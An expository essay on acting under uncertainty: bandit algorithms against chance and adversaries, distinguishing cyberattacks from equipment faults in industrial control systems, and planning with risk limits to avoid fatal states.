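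Suppose the guard believes his opponent is a thief who can carry off the same amount from either site. Such a thief goes wherever the guard is less likely to be. If the guard stands at A just over half the time, the thief chooses B, and the expected loss is about 2, compared with 2.86 under the minimax rule. But if the opponent is really an arsonist, he will strike A, and the expected loss will be almost 5. The minimax rule requires no assumption about the opponent's motives, but a correct assumption can reduce the expected loss.

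*Coordinating randomized policies for increasing security of agent systems* (Paruchuri and colleagues, 2009) proposes maximising entropy if the patrol knows nothing about the adversary and solving a game if it has partial information. The US Coast Guard has since used the game approach in its patrols. In 2013, Bo An and colleagues described its planner, which assumes "quantal response", meaning that an adversary chooses better targets more often but not always. The plan therefore depends less on the opponent calculating perfectly.

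### An agent that doesn't know which it faces

The guard could compare his rules because he knew the losses. But an agent often has to learn from experience which action is best, without knowing whether chance or an opponent determines the results. Researchers study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines whose payouts the player doesn't know.

Suppose a courier robot chooses between two roads every day. Its reward is the fraction of parcels it delivers on time, and it never finds out what it would have earned on the other road that day. Its regret after T days is the total reward it would have earned by always taking whichever road turned out better overall, minus the total it did earn. A robot that tries both roads for too long wastes days on the worse one, but if it settles too early, it may settle on the wrong one.

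If each road's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution, the problem is stochastic. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that regret must then grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of T for any method that does reasonably well whatever the distributions are. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple algorithm, UCB1, that achieves this growth. After trying each road once, the robot takes the one with the highest value of

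average reward so far + √(2 ln t / number of times taken)

where t is the number of days so far. The second term is large for a road the robot has rarely taken, so it goes back occasionally to check. If Δ_i is the difference in mean reward between road i and the best road, expected regret is at most

8 Σ (ln T)/Δ_i + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_i

where the first sum leaves out the best road.

A gang with a copy of the robot's program can defeat UCB1, because the algorithm contains no randomness. Every morning the gang works out which road the robot will take and blocks it, so the robot earns nothing. The other road is clear each day, so at least one of the two roads is clear on at least half of the T days, and regret is at least T/2.

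In the adversarial version of the problem, rewards can follow any sequence. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) introduced an algorithm for this case called Exp3. It keeps a weight for each of the K roads. With a small probability γ it chooses a road uniformly at random, and otherwise it chooses at random in proportion to the weights. It then divides the reward by the probability of having chosen that road, to compensate for the days when it didn't choose that road, and increases the road's weight exponentially in the result. With γ tuned to the number of days T, expected regret is at most 2.63√(TK ln K). No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(KT).

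Auer and colleagues prove the √(KT) limit with purely random rewards, so the gap between logarithmic and square-root growth is not due to having an opponent. In their proof, the difference between the best option and the others shrinks as T grows, so the player never has quite enough evidence to find the best one. Logarithmic growth holds when that difference is fixed. An opponent gains his advantage against an algorithm like UCB1, whose choices he can predict.

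Exp3 also works for the guard if he doesn't know that the sites are worth 10 and 4, and learns only what he loses each night. It slowly brings his average loss towards 2.86 against any arsonist. Tuned for 10,000 nights, or 27 years, it guarantees an average loss of at most about 3.17.

### One algorithm for both cases

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could have small regret in both cases. Their algorithm, SAO, first assumes that the rewards are random. It tries the options until one looks clearly better, then mostly takes that one while sampling the others at a falling rate. After every round it checks whether the results still fit the assumption, for example whether the favourite is still ahead but not by too much. If a check fails, it switches permanently to a version of Exp3. Its regret is of order (K/Δ) log²T log K when the rewards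 are random, where Δ is the smallest difference from the best option, and √(KT) log^(3/2)T log K against an adversary. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) keeps the strategy of testing for non-random rewards and tightens the bounds.

Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, proposed, never has to decide which case it is in. It always chooses at random, and gives option i the probability

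w_i = 4 / (η(L_i − z))²

L_i is the estimated total loss from option i, η is a learning rate of 2/√t, and z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If road i is worse by Δ a day, its estimated total loss exceeds the better road's by about Δt, and the formula gives it a probability of about 1/(Δ²t). Over T days, the robot takes the worse road about (ln T)/Δ² times and loses an extra Δ each time, so its regret is about (ln T)/Δ. If the better road deteriorates, the estimates move closer together and the robot tries the other road more often.

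To compare the bounds numerically, suppose there are two roads and a million days, and that if chance determines which parcels arrive on time, 90% do on one road and 60% on the other.

| Algorithm | Regret if chance decides, at most | Regret if an adversary decides |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 370 | Can reach 500,000 or more |
| Exp3 | 3,097 | At most 3,097 |
| Tsallis-INF | 292 | At most 5,658 |

These are guarantees, and actual results are often better. When Zimmert and Seldin tested the algorithms on random rewards averaging near one half, a refined version of Tsallis-INF did almost as well as Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, and clearly better than UCB1 and Exp3. They then tested an environment where the same option was always better by the same amount, but the general level of rewards moved up and down. UCB1 and Thompson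 sampling had almost linear regret there, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

The analysis also covers chance mixed with some sabotage. If a gang interferes on 1,000 of the million days, the guarantee for Tsallis-INF rises from 292 to about 1,400. For a courier that expects mostly traffic and the occasional ambush, this guarantee would be more useful than one for pure chance or constant sabotage.

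The guarantees for Tsallis-INF concern pseudo-regret, which compares the robot's results with those of the single option that is best on average. Expected regret is a stricter measure. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm with the best possible pseudo-regret against chance can also have the best possible expected regret against an adversary who adapts to its choices.

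Regret can also be misleading when an opponent adapts. Suppose a thief robs any robot that takes the same road three days in a row, and the courier robot avoids him by switching roads. The north road was clear every day, so the regret calculation compares the courier with a robot that always went north and was never robbed, even though the thief would have robbed that robot on the third day.

### Losses that end the game

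All these guarantees assume that the agent can recover from a bad choice and choose again tomorrow. They also require a limit on how much it can lose in one round, and they get weaker as that limit rises. In the version of the Tsallis-INF theorem in *Online Learning* (2019), the bound against an adversary is 32L√((K − 1)T), where L is the largest possible loss in a round. If losing the robot counts as losing 10,000 days' deliveries, the bound for two roads and a million days is 320 million days' deliveries, far more than the robot could make in a million days.

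A large number doesn't fully capture the loss of a robot, because a lost robot makes no further choices. Suppose one of the two roads ends at an unfenced canal. UCB1 sends the robot down each road once before comparing them, so it loses the robot by the second day. Exp3 picks the canal road on the first day with probability one half. If each lost robot were replaced, Exp3 tuned for a million days would send at least 449 robots into the canal on average, because it never completely stops trying either road.

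The bandit model has no states, so it cannot represent a robot at the bottom of a canal. A Markov decision process has states, so a planner can use one to require that a randomised policy also keep the risk of reaching a fatal state below a limit.

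## Telling an attack from a fault

A guard who knows how likely an arsonist is can decide whether to stay at one site or move between sites at random. To estimate that likelihood, he has to work out which past fires were arson.

An anomaly detector compares a machine's readings with its past behaviour, or with a model of the machine, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. If the water level in a tank falls faster than the flow through the open valves would cause, the alarm goes off whether a pipe has burst or an intruder has opened a drain, because both have the same effect on the readings. Finding the cause takes other evidence, such as where the disturbance entered or who was logged in at the time.

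The word "fault" can obscure this difference because it is used in two senses. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in computer-controlled machinery, uses it for any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal, including one that an attack causes intentionally. Researchers who try to tell attacks from faults use it only for a deviation that nobody intends.

### What plant staff do with an alarm

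Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 people who work on industrial control systems, the networks of sensors, computers, valves and motors that run a plant. The interviewees were researchers at test facilities, security experts, and engineers at steel and water plants. Eighteen of them either had adopted no measure for telling an attack from a fault or had not come across an algorithm that was even close to robust at doing so.

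Confusing an attack with a fault matters because plants respond differently to each. When staff suspect a fault, a maintenance team repairs the part or switches to a spare line, often while the process keeps running. When they suspect an attack, they may shut the plant down for hours. One interviewee saw "no need to shut the whole system" over what might be a fault. Another said staff may not carry out forensics if they believe the incident isn't an attack. Ahmed and colleagues add that faults are frequent, so an intelligent attacker could go unnoticed among the routine repairs.

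Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but both mistakes have happened. In June 2017 an emergency shutdown controller failed at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, says the plant sent it the main processors for analysis. Cutting the power had cleared their memory, so Schneider could no longer check for an attack. It found the parts in working order and returned them. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later attack, says Schneider didn't investigate thoroughly enough, which gave the intruders two more months in the network. In August six controllers shut down, and investigators found TRITON, a malicious program for tampering with safety controllers. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues,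 2022) reports that the plant consulted security specialists only after repeated failures.

In 2011, investigators in Illinois mistook a pump failure at a water plant for an attack. They noticed that somebody had logged in from Russia five months earlier, and assumed that a hacker had stolen a contractor's password. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the contractor himself had logged in while on holiday there. ICS-CERT, a US government team that investigated the incident, found no evidence of stolen credentials.

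Ahmed and colleagues suggest several clues that might distinguish attacks from faults. They expect faults to be abrupt and brief, and attacks to last longer and affect several devices at once. For example, a jammed inlet valve changes the reading on the flow meter behind it, but a broken flow meter doesn't move the valve. An attacker who falsifies the meter must therefore also interfere with the valve if he wants the two to agree. These are proposals for research, and some have obvious exceptions, such as a bearing that wears out over months or an intruder who keeps his attack short.

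### The direction of a disturbance

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, use the fact that faults and attacks may push a machine in different directions. They describe its state by a list of quantities x, which changes at the rate

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + η

A describes how the machine behaves by itself, u is the list of commands, B describes the effect of each command, and η is an unknown disturbance. If an intruder adds α to the commands, η = Bα. If a fault of size f occurs, η = Ef, where E describes how known faults affect the machine.

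The method first estimates η. A simulated copy of the machine receives the same commands, and a correction continually pushes it towards the measured state. Once the copy keeps up with the real machine, the smoothed correction equals the disturbance. The method then calculates

M(η) = ‖(I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ)η‖ − ‖(I − E(EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ)η‖

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the distance from η to the nearest disturbance an attacker could produce, and the second is the distance to the nearest one a fault could produce. A negative M indicates an attack, a positive M a fault, and zero means that the test cannot tell.

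In Roy and Dey's numerical example, B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5). Suppose the two quantities are a tank's temperature and pressure. Each unit of tampering with the heater's commands then raises temperature by 3 and pressure by 2 per second, while a blocked vent raises them by 2 and 5. On a graph, the possible attacks form one line through the origin and the possible faults form another.

| Estimated disturbance | Distance from attacks | Distance from faults | M | Diagnosis |
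|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.28 | 2.60 | −2.32 | Attack |
| (3, 7) | 4.16 | 0.19 | 3.97 | Fault |

Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack, and M settled on the correct sign both times. For the fault, M took 0.2 seconds to turn positive because the estimate of η had to settle first.

Suppose the heater's own switch can stick, which also raises temperature by 3 and pressure by 2. For this fault, the two lines coincide and M is zero for every disturbance. A more accurate estimate or a different formula wouldn't help, because the attack and the fault can both explain the same η.

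Roy and Dey call an attack that exploits such an overlap "fault-mimicking", and give the attacker's command as α = B†Ef, where B† is a generalised inverse of B. This command copies the fault exactly only if the attacker can produce Ef. With the blocked vent and f = 1, it gives α = 16/13 and a disturbance of about (3.7, 2.5), whereas the fault would cause (2, 5). M is then −2.5, so the test still classifies this as an attack.

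An intruder who controls more commands can imitate more faults. If he controls the vent as well as the heater, and the two push in different directions, he can combine them to produce any disturbance on the graph. The first distance is then always zero, and M can never be positive. For a real fault, M is zero if the estimate is perfect and usually slightly negative if it isn't, so the rule would report most faults as attacks.

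The test also identifies only the route by which a problem entered the system, so intent has to be inferred. It classifies a programming error that sends the heater wrong commands as an attack, and a rag that a saboteur stuffs into the vent as a fault. The labels are reliable only if wrong commands always come from opponents and blocked vents are always accidental.

Roy and Dey further assume that faults and attacks never happen at the same time and that no one has falsified the sensor readings. An intruder who turns up the heater could subtract the expected rise from the temperature reading, so the controller would detect nothing unusual. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second detector at the machine. The detector at the controller checks whether the readings fit the commands the controller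 sent, and the one at the machine checks whether the commands that arrive fit the true readings. A fault sets off only the first detector, because the controller still responds correctly to what the sensors report, while the disguised attack sets off only the second.

In simulations of a pilotless aircraft, both detectors went off when a fault and a disguised attack coincided. But when the intruder replayed old sensor readings, only the detector on the aircraft went off, even if there was also a fault, because the old readings hid the fault from the other detector.

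### Following the data through the software

*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding where a value went wrong in software that manages small power sources such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. The method starts from an incident report that names the suspicious measurements. An analyst finds the program variables that hold them, and an algorithm traces the data back to where it entered the program and forward to the commands the program sends out. The algorithm then removes the less informative steps, which in one example reduced the map of the data's path from 57 points to 41.

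The method next compares three records of each measurement: the one made in the field, the network packet that carried it, and the program's log. It also checks the value against a histogram of normal readings. It looks along the traced path for variables that changed in a way their inputs don't explain.

| What the records contain | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| An abnormal value in all three, and correct calculations | Equipment fault |
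| One value in the field and another in the packet and log | False data injected on the way |
| A variable in the program that its inputs don't explain | An attack that overwrote the program's memory |

Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases. In the first, an abnormal reading of 1,972,302 appeared in all three records (the field reading, the packet and the log) and was diagnosed as a fault. In the second, the field reading was 1,156,740 but the packet and log had 1,430,308, which pointed to injected data. The next two were attacks on the program's memory. One also had unusual readings in all three records, so it would have looked like a fault without the trace through the program. The diagnoses in these four cases were all correct.

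The fifth case began with a real fault and the same abnormal reading as the first case. An attacker then changed the value in the packet to 1,896,739. The records no longer matched, so the diagnosis was injected data. That was correct about the tampering but left out the fault, so staff would look for an intruder while the faulty equipment stayed in service.

The five cases show how the method works but not how often it is right. Ahsan and colleagues constructed the sequences of events themselves, and they leave measurements of accuracy to future work. An analyst still has to choose the relevant path and draw the conclusion, and missing logs can hide a pattern. If an intruder tampers with the sensor itself, where the trace begins, all three records will agree on the false value, as they would after a fault.

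### Base rates and imitation

Even a good warning sign can be weak evidence if attacks are rare. Suppose a plant has 100 faults and 1 attack a year, and that a login from abroad precedes 90% of attacks and 5% of faults. In an average year, the sign accompanies 0.9 attacks and 5 faults. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack given the sign is

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 100) = 0.9 / 5.9 ≈ 15%

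Without any information about logins, the probability of an attack is 1 in 101, or about 1%. The login sign multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, but a fault is still more than five times as likely. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability of an attack to 76%.

Failures that occur close together may share a cause, so they can't be assumed to be independent evidence of an attack. In November 2026, outages hit US air traffic control, a large bank, an airline, Apple and the National Security Agency within days of one another. Mint's *US intelligence chief rules out cyberattack* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, agreed that the timing raised questions but attributed the outages to separate maintenance work and technical changes. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, the political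 scientist Sarah Kreps was fairly confident that most resulted from a rush to repair newly revealed weaknesses. Another academic, Vasant Dhar, objected that "no one has fully explained anything". If Kreps is right, most of the outages had a common cause that wasn't an attack, and anyone who treated each as independent evidence of an attack would have become far too confident that one had occurred.

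An attacker can also change the numbers. Suppose he learns that the plant watches for foreign logins and connects through a local computer instead, so that the sign appears in only 5% of attacks. The probability of an attack given the sign becomes

(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 100) = 0.05 / 5.05 ≈ 1%

This is the same as having no information. If he reduces the figure to 1%, a foreign login even becomes evidence of a fault.

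How often the sign accompanies faults depends on things like contractors' holidays, which the plant's monitoring doesn't change, but attackers can choose how often their attacks show it. They can therefore make an attack look like a fault, and a test that recognised every past attack may miss the next one.

An attacker who imitates faults can only do damage that a fault might do, at about the rate at which faults occur. A plant that can survive its ordinary faults can survive a faithful copy of one. But the attacker still has the advantage of choosing when the failure happens. He could make a pump fail on the hottest day of the year, and the failure would not look unusual.

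### Acting before the cause is known

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had little time to diagnose the air traffic outage. On 13 November 2026, controllers began reporting intermittent radar and communications signals, a problem that affected 17 of the 22 regional centres for high-altitude traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). A new router in Arkansas had set off a flood of messages. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, compared the flood to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a network with traffic, except that it came from within.

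The FAA grounded flights nationwide nearly three weeks before it identified the probable root cause, a bad installation on a faulty fibre-optic line, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Grounding aircraft was a sensible response to unreliable radar whether the cause was an attack or a fault, but other responses help in one case and do harm in the other.

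| Response | If the cause is a fault | If the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on a mechanical relief valve | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, and no intruder can reprogram it |
| Copy memory and logs before switching anything off | Helps engineers find the defect | Preserves traces of the intruder |
| Remove the failed controller and fit a new one | Restores service | May erase evidence, and leaves the intruder in the network |
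| Switch to an identical spare | Restores service | Gives the intruder a second machine with the same weakness |
| Cut all outside connections | Prevents the manufacturer from helping remotely | Shuts out an intruder who works from outside |
| Shut down the whole plant | Loses production, perhaps needlessly | Stops the process before the intruder can do more harm |

Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical protection such as relief valves and dikes around hazardous material, partly because it lets a plant keep running while specialists restore its safety controllers. They also want operators to learn to recognise possible attacks when handling faults, and to have a plan for calling in outside investigators. At the Saudi plant, copying the controller's memory in June might have exposed the intruders two months earlier.

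The probability of an attack matters for the responses that help in only one case. Suppose a shutdown causes a loss of 10 units and prevents a loss of 200 if there is an attack. Shutting down is then worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds 10/200, or 5%. While the foreign login is a reliable sign of an attack, the probability is 15% and the plant should shut down. It would do so about six times a year, five of them for faults. Once the attacker has learned to imitate faults, the probability is 1% and the plant should keep running, as the attacker wants.

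A simple check can be more useful than choosing to treat an incident as an attack or as a fault. The contractor in Illinois told the Associated Press that he could have cleared up the matter quickly if investigators had called him.

Even a response that suits both attacks and faults can do harm if repeated. Suppose a rover stops whenever the map from its scout disagrees with its own camera. Stopping protects it from a faulty scout and from a forger, but an intruder who only wants to delay it can send a bad map every morning. After a few such mornings, the rover could ignore the scout's maps and drive slowly by its own camera, without knowing whether a fault or an attacker caused the bad maps.

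## Planning to stay out of fatal states

A rover may know that falling into a crater would destroy it even if it cannot tell whether a fault or an intruder spoiled its map. An agent that knows which states are fatal and what its actions do still has to find a plan that reaches its goal while avoiding those states. If no plan is certain to avoid them, it has to keep the risk acceptably low.

### Conditions on a plan

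*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it hasn't copied to tape. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Barley and colleagues reprinted the paper in the workshop volume.

Weld and Etzioni don't attempt a full definition of harm. They let the user state two types of condition, "dont-disturb" and "restore". Let W₀ be the world at the start and W_j the world after the j-th of n actions. Then a plan satisfies

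- dont-disturb(C) if, whenever C is true in W₀, it is also true in every W_j
- restore(C) if, whenever C is true in W₀, it is also true in W_n, unless the goal requires C to be false

A dont-disturb condition can protect files that have no copy on tape. A restore condition can make the agent recompress any files it unpacked while working. Dont-disturb conditions take priority over the user's orders, and orders take priority over restore conditions. The agent will therefore refuse an order that it can carry out only by deleting an uncopied file, but it will leave a file unpacked if the order requires that.

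Neither condition requires the agent to fix violations that existed before it acted. For example, an agent instructed to keep files private doesn't have to hide a file that is already public. As a result, dont-disturb conditions can't contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb condition. If an effect conflicts with a condition, the planner can respond in four ways.

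| Response | What the planner does | Deleting an uncopied file |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts the action because its effect was already true at the start | Impossible, because the file exists |
| Confront | Prevents the circumstances in which the action has that effect | Impossible, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | Adds a step that makes the effect harmless | Copy the file to tape first |
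| Refuse | Drops the action and looks for another | Free some space in another way |

Each comparison is quick, but the effect on the whole search is hard to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, or may never stop. To satisfy restore conditions, the planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal, then adds steps to clean up. This can fail if the original plan makes a mess that nothing can undo, even when a tidier plan exists.

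The method also assumes that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has one predictable result. None of these assumptions holds for a rover on a loose slope. If a dont-disturb condition protected the rover itself against every possible accident, the rover might never leave its lander.

### A limit on risk

Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, allows some chance of disaster but sets a limit on it. The risk ρ^π(x), the chance of ever entering a fatal state from x under policy π, obeys a recursion:

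- ρ^π(x) = 1 if x is fatal
- ρ^π(x) = 0 if the trip has ended safely in x
- ρ^π(x) = Σ_x′ p(x′ | x, π(x)) ρ^π(x′) otherwise

Suppose a route crosses two patches of loose sand, and the rover has a 0.02 probability of being lost on the first and 0.03 on the second. The risk just before the second patch is 0.03. The risk before the first patch is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0494, or about 5%.

Geibel and Wysotzki point out that risk, like expected reward, is the expected total of a signal. For risk, the signal is 1 when the agent first enters a fatal state and 0 at every other step, so the usual methods for calculating expected rewards also work for risk. But planners often discount later rewards, for example by 10% per step. Discounting risk in the same way would make a fatal accident 20 steps away count for only 12% of its probability.

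With a limit ω, the planner maximises the value V^π(x₀) from the starting state x₀, subject to ρ^π(x₀) ≤ ω. If the model is known and every trip ends, the linear programme for the surveillance aircraft needs only one more constraint:

Σ_s Σ_a x(s,a) p(s,a,fatal) ≤ ω

The left-hand side adds up the expected number of entries into fatal states, which equals the risk because the agent can enter only once.

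Geibel and Wysotzki use a different search, which also works when the agent has only experience or a simulator to learn from. They give each policy the score ξV^π − ρ^π. With ξ = 0, the highest-scoring policy is the safest one, so its risk shows whether any policy can meet the limit. They then raise ξ in steps, giving reward more weight, until the risk exceeds the limit.

They tried this on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them fatal, where about one move in five went in the wrong direction. The risk limit was 0.13. The safest policy stayed below it from all 25 non-fatal squares and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two squares. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that took some of the more rewarding moves and still met the limit everywhere.

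### What a penalty gets wrong

Suppose a rover can return to its lander by a short route, which uses 4 units of battery and has a 5% risk of losing the rover, or by a long route, which uses 10 units and has a 0.5% risk. Only the long route meets the designer's risk limit of 2%. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of D units for losing the rover, the expected totals are 4 + 0.05D for the short route and 10 + 0.005D for the long one. The long route has the lower total only if D is above about 133. The designer needs to know both risks to calculate this threshold, and a designer who knows them can apply the limit directly.

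A penalty for failure can even lead a planner to choose a plan that is worse in every respect the operator cares about. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) compares a plan that always succeeds at a cost of 20 with one that succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25 and otherwise fails early at a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10 for failure, the second plan's expected cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19, so the planner chooses it because its early failures lower the average. Requiring a success rate of at least 40% wouldn't change the choice.

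Kolobov, Mausam and Weld's *Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs with Dead Ends* describes another anomaly. The paper uses "dead end" for any state from which the agent can't reach its goal, including a walled yard where a robot is trapped but unharmed. Suppose the penalty for a dead end is 100, and the only action in some state costs 1.01 and leads to the goal 1% of the time and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so this state counts as worse than a dead end, even though the agent can still reach the goal from it. A higher penalty would fix this example, but there are similar examples for every finite penalty.

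Their remedy is to let the agent give up and accept the penalty whenever continuing would cost more. This suits someone travelling to a concert, who loses at most the price of the ticket. For climbers on Everest, they propose finding the plans with the highest chance of success and then choosing the one with the lowest cost. Under that rule, our rover would accept any increase in cost for even the smallest reduction in risk.

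Roche and colleagues' planner instead lets the operator set a minimum chance of success, and minimises the average cost of only the successful trips. On 16 test problems, it reduced this cost by 10% to 50% on average compared with the safest policy. A planner that combined a success threshold with penalties reduced it by 0% to 40%. These averages cover 20 thresholds, including some that allow the agent to fail most of the time, so they overstate the likely savings on missions that must nearly always succeed.

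If only successful trips count toward the average, a planner can improve its result by losing a slow rover. Suppose nine rovers return after 20 hours and a tenth is late and would need 60. The average is 24 hours if the tenth returns and 20 if it is lost, so the planner does better by losing it, provided the threshold permits another failure. The algorithm of Roche and colleagues has the same problem. It scores a successful trip as its cost minus a constant and a failed trip as zero, then minimizes the score, so failure scores better than success once a trip has cost more than the constant. An operator who wants the rovers back should therefore also assign a cost to losing them.

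*Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (2026), by the same three researchers, gives a formula for a reward large enough to guarantee the chance of success that the operator requests, so nobody has to guess the number. In our two-route example, with a required success rate of 98% and a reward set this way, the rover would take the long route every time, at a cost of 10.

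### A limit met on average

The rover can do better by choosing its route at random. If it takes the short route one time in three, its risk is exactly at the limit:

- risk: ⅓ × 5% + ⅔ × 0.5% = 2%
- average cost: ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 10 = 8

The rover randomises because the long route leaves part of the permitted risk unused and neither route has a risk between 0.5% and 5%. Unlike the guard with two sites, it has no opponent to surprise.

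*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports a similar saving in a simulation where a robot had to limit its chance of a contact in a picking zone. A method that in effect mixed routes had an average cost of 25.49, versus 29.35 for the best single policy within the limit. The average contact rate stayed within the limit, but individual runs could exceed it.

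The timing of the agent's random choice can also matter. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) construct a case that can be pictured as a rover trying to cross a ridge. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.099, destroys the rover with probability 0.001, and otherwise leaves it where it was. The rover can also wait for any length of time. If it keeps trying, it will eventually cross with probability 0.99 or be destroyed with probability 0.01.

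If the limit is just below that, at 0.0099, a rover that tosses a coin before each attempt can meet it only by never trying. With any chance of trying, however small, the rover will eventually cross or be lost, so its risk is 0.01. But if the rover draws once at the start, committing to try with probability 0.99 and to wait forever otherwise, its risk is 0.0099 and it crosses 98% of the time. Omidi and colleagues prove that one draw between two fixed policies is always enough to reach the best possible result in problems of this kind.

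Whether a limit met only on average is acceptable depends on whom it protects. A company that sends out 300 rovers by the one-in-three rule can expect to lose five of the 100 on the short route and one of the 200 on the long route, a total of 2% of the fleet. It saves 600 units of battery compared with sending every rover on the long route. If the company cares only about total losses, it has no reason to object to a limit that is met only on average.

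A passenger might object to choosing the route by lottery. Her risk is 2% before the draw but rises to 5% if the short route comes up, and the operator knows this before she leaves. If the operator has promised that no trip will exceed 2%, the limit has to apply after the draw, and she must take the long route. Geibel and Wysotzki's formulation can express this promise because it lets the designer choose the states in which the limit must hold. Including the start of the short route among those states rules out the lottery.

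Replanning can also spoil the lottery. If the rover replans and draws once more whenever its first draw is the long route, its overall chance of taking the short route rises from 1/3 to 5/9 and its risk from 2% to 3%. An inspector who sees a single trip can't tell whether the rover followed the rule. *Vulcan* (2018) presents a planner for large problems with risk limits and favors deterministic policies, partly because people can interpret and repeat them more easily. With a deterministic policy, our rover loses 2 units a trip, which seems reasonable when people are on board and a lot when they aren't.

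### Events outside the agent's control

A risk limit requires probabilities, which a planner may not have for the movements of other vehicles. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) instead plan for everything that could happen. In one of their test problems, an underwater vehicle has to collect samples while ships pass through the area. After each move the vehicle makes, any ship may move or stay put, and a ship that enters the vehicle's square destroys it.

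They call a state safe if no sequence of outside events can turn it into a dead end while the agent does nothing. A square that ships never enter is safe. The vehicle may still have to cross a shipping lane, so the planner looks for a robust plan, a sequence of actions that works whatever the ships do. For each step, the planner lists the facts that events might have made false by then, and allows an action only if the action depends on none of them. In one example, the vehicle can cross because it needs five steps and a ship needs eight to reach its path.

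Long robust plans are rare, because the ships could be almost anywhere after enough steps. The planner first looks for a route with at most one unsafe step in a row, then two, and so on. The vehicle follows the route as far as it can be sure of reaching another safe state, then checks again where the ships are. If the next stretch is no longer robust, it looks for a detour, and if there is none, it waits.

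Chrpa and colleagues compared this method with three others on six problems with ships and six in which an agent crosses platforms that shrink and disappear. They ran each problem 100 times.

| Method | Successful runs per 100, ships | Successful runs per 100, platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 49–98 | 1–24 |
| Replan after every event | 47–93 | 0–15 |
| Retreat when a dead end is a few events away | 80–100 | 83–100 |
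| Plan from one safe state to the next | 100 | 100 |

Replanning after every event didn't help much because by then the agent was often already trapped. A general planner that tried to prepare for every combination of events solved only one of the twelve problems within half an hour.

The method can make an agent miss opportunities. When an agent faces three shrinking platforms in a row, it has no robust plan, so Chrpa and colleagues' agent would wait at the edge forever, even though it could step on to the first platform, watch the others, and step back if necessary.

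The guarantee doesn't depend on how likely each event is, so it also holds against a hostile captain, as long as his ship can make only the moves in the model. But he can keep the vehicle waiting by patrolling the lane, whereas ordinary traffic would sooner or later leave a gap.

### Deciding whether a state is safe

Chrpa and colleagues rely on experts to specify the safe states in advance. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) instead work out which states are safe from a model and a description of the "fail states" the agent must avoid. They call a state safe if some policy starting there is certain to avoid every fail state, whereas the definition for the underwater vehicle concerns an agent that does nothing. A vehicle in a shipping lane can be safe by Schmalz and Jain's definition if it has time to move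 away.

The simplest algorithm works backwards. It marks every fail state as unsafe, then every action that could lead to an unsafe state, then every state in which all actions are unsafe, and repeats this until nothing changes. Its running time is proportional to the number of possible transitions, but on Schmalz and Jain's test problems it ran out of memory because there were too many fail states to list.

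An earlier algorithm, TarjanSafe, searches forwards from the state in question and often finds a safe policy after looking at few others. But it can examine the same states repeatedly. Schmalz and Jain give an example with d layers of states in which it has to follow 2^d paths through only 2d + 2 states. With 30 layers, that is about a billion paths through 62 states.

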